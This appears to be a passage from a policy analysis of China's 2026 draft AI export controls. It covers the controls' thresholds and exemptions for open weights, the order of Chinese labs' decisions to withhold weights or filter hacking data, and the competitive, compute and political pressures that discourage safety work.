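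The draft also covers leading models in general. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting a model's weights or core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

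No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have met the first condition. The largest used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, meet the second. The third could cover almost any popular model. Fangcun's report described DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter in the week after its release, which might be enough to meet the condition even though more capable models exist. A high ranking for safety could also bring a model under the controls, which is odd because the ministry defends the rule on safety grounds.

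The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size condition more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. If this is correct, fewer large models would need a licence.

For open-weight developers, the exemptions may matter more than the thresholds. The ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, said that technology already public through open-source releases would fall outside the controls. Exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences and could proceed once the company registered them. In its headline, Concordia AI called the draft "not the end of open weight". ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to release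 models before the rules become final, because those models would already be public.

The draft has more than one purpose. The ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure by malicious groups. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and Charles Li of the security research company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A company that kept its weights closed to protect a national asset would reduce the risk of misuse without adopting a safety practice.

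### The order of events

Officials had shown concern before the draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that closed-door talks about foreign access to leading models took place in June 2026 and involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. DeepSeek apparently did not take part, according to InfoCity, a Russian-language site relaying Reuters.

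| Date | Government action or outside finding | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | |
| November 2025 | Content rules take effect | |
| May 2026 | Three-level proposal at the Supreme People's Court | |
| June and July 2026 | Ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai | |
| 17 July | Xi mentions loss of control; NIST publishes the GLM-5.2 tests | |
| 23–27 July | British and American report on Kimi K3 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights as planned |
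| 14 August | | Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights |
| By 23 September | Framework 3.0 | |
| 16 October | Draft export controls | |
| 23 October | | Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro with hacking material filtered out |
| 27 October | News of Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek | |
| 4 November | | Tencent launches Hy4, also filtered; Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
| 16 November | | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without weights |
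| 3 December | | News of DeepSeek's policy |

The published draft can't have caused the delay of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai announced that delay nine weeks earlier. It almost certainly didn't cause Moonshot's filtering either, because Moonshot had removed material from two stages of training and could hardly have repeated both on a model of that size in the seven days after the draft. Tencent had 19 days, which also seems too short. Ding and Anderson present the reduced cyber abilities as following the government's proposal. They have the order right, but the proposal probably doesn't explain how the companies trained these models. The draft could still have affected what the companies chose to announce.

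Withholding weights requires no retraining, so the draft rules much more plausibly explain Alibaba's decision a month later to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. Webster notes that Alibaba had returned to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, which makes the decision look more like a change of course. But the promised automatic licences would have left Alibaba free to publish, and deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export even if its weights were closed. Alibaba may have preferred to wait for the final rules, or wanted to earn more from its cloud business.

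Given the order of events, the private talks could have caused the delay. Z.ai knew by July that officials were considering limits on models like its own, and a visible delay would have been a sensible way to show it could manage the risk itself. There is no direct evidence that it reasoned this way. Graylin and colleagues also report that the heads of Chinese labs said in July that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the labs did not yet know of the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plans were narrower than a general move to closed weights. The lab heads' statement also doesn't rule out pressure to make open models safer.

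DeepSeek's policy came last, so its timing rules out almost none of the possible influences on it. Its content is more informative. The draft can explain why the policy covers cyberattacks, but not why it covers its three other risk areas.

The subjects that Moonshot and Tencent are known to have filtered all concern hacking, which also suggests that they were responding to the July tests and the government's concerns. Closed developers have tracked biological weapons for years, and OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, so a Chinese company working through closed developers' frameworks would probably have dealt with biology too. Anthropic may still have been an influence, because its best-known restriction of 2026 also concerned a model that was good at hacking.

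### What discourages uptake

A company that delays a release falls behind its competitors. Webster argues that open releases bring Chinese startups the attention they need to find investors and staff. Li Zixuan said that Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that its rival DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind about openness. A company can see the possible gains from openness within days, while the benefit of longer testing is preventing an attack that might never have happened anyway.

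Users also like models that refuse less. The complaints about GLM-5.3 came from people who otherwise praised it, and one reply in the same discussion said refusals were "not an issue at all" for open-weight models, presumably because users can remove them. Some of this demand is legitimate, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack shows. But relaxing refusals for defenders also relaxes them for attackers, such as the hackers in CrowdStrike's report, who chose an open-weight model for less legitimate reasons.

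Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had 5% as much computing power as the US. The four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Several people at Chinese labs told Graylin that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety, and that American chip controls therefore make models less safe.

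They have an interest in saying so, since they want the chips. The argument is reasonable for expensive work, such as retraining a model with trillions of parameters to see what an attacker could turn it into, but it is a poor excuse for skipping simpler tests. Ten attempts at the British institute's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, and publishing existing results would cost almost nothing.

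Scarce computing power also encourages open release. A company with few chips has trouble serving its users while training its next model. Once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for those users, but the developer then has less control over how people use it.

The politics of open weights add another pressure. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* describes a debate in the United States over how to limit the risks without slowing the growth of the US technology industry, while the US government threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions. In July 2026 an industry letter argued for open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to it. Anthropic sells only closed models, which gives competing developers an obvious reason to discount his warnings, and companies that build products on free weights have an equally obvious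 reason to defend them.

Attitudes inside the labs may be the most lasting obstacle. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that they find the existing rules burdensome. A lab with this attitude will do what the regulator checks. Until late 2026 regulators mostly checked content, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that even the first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms. If officials start checking whether models help with cyberattacks, such a lab will probably respond quickly. But it will have little reason to look for dangers that nobody has asked about, which for most of these companies still include loss of control.
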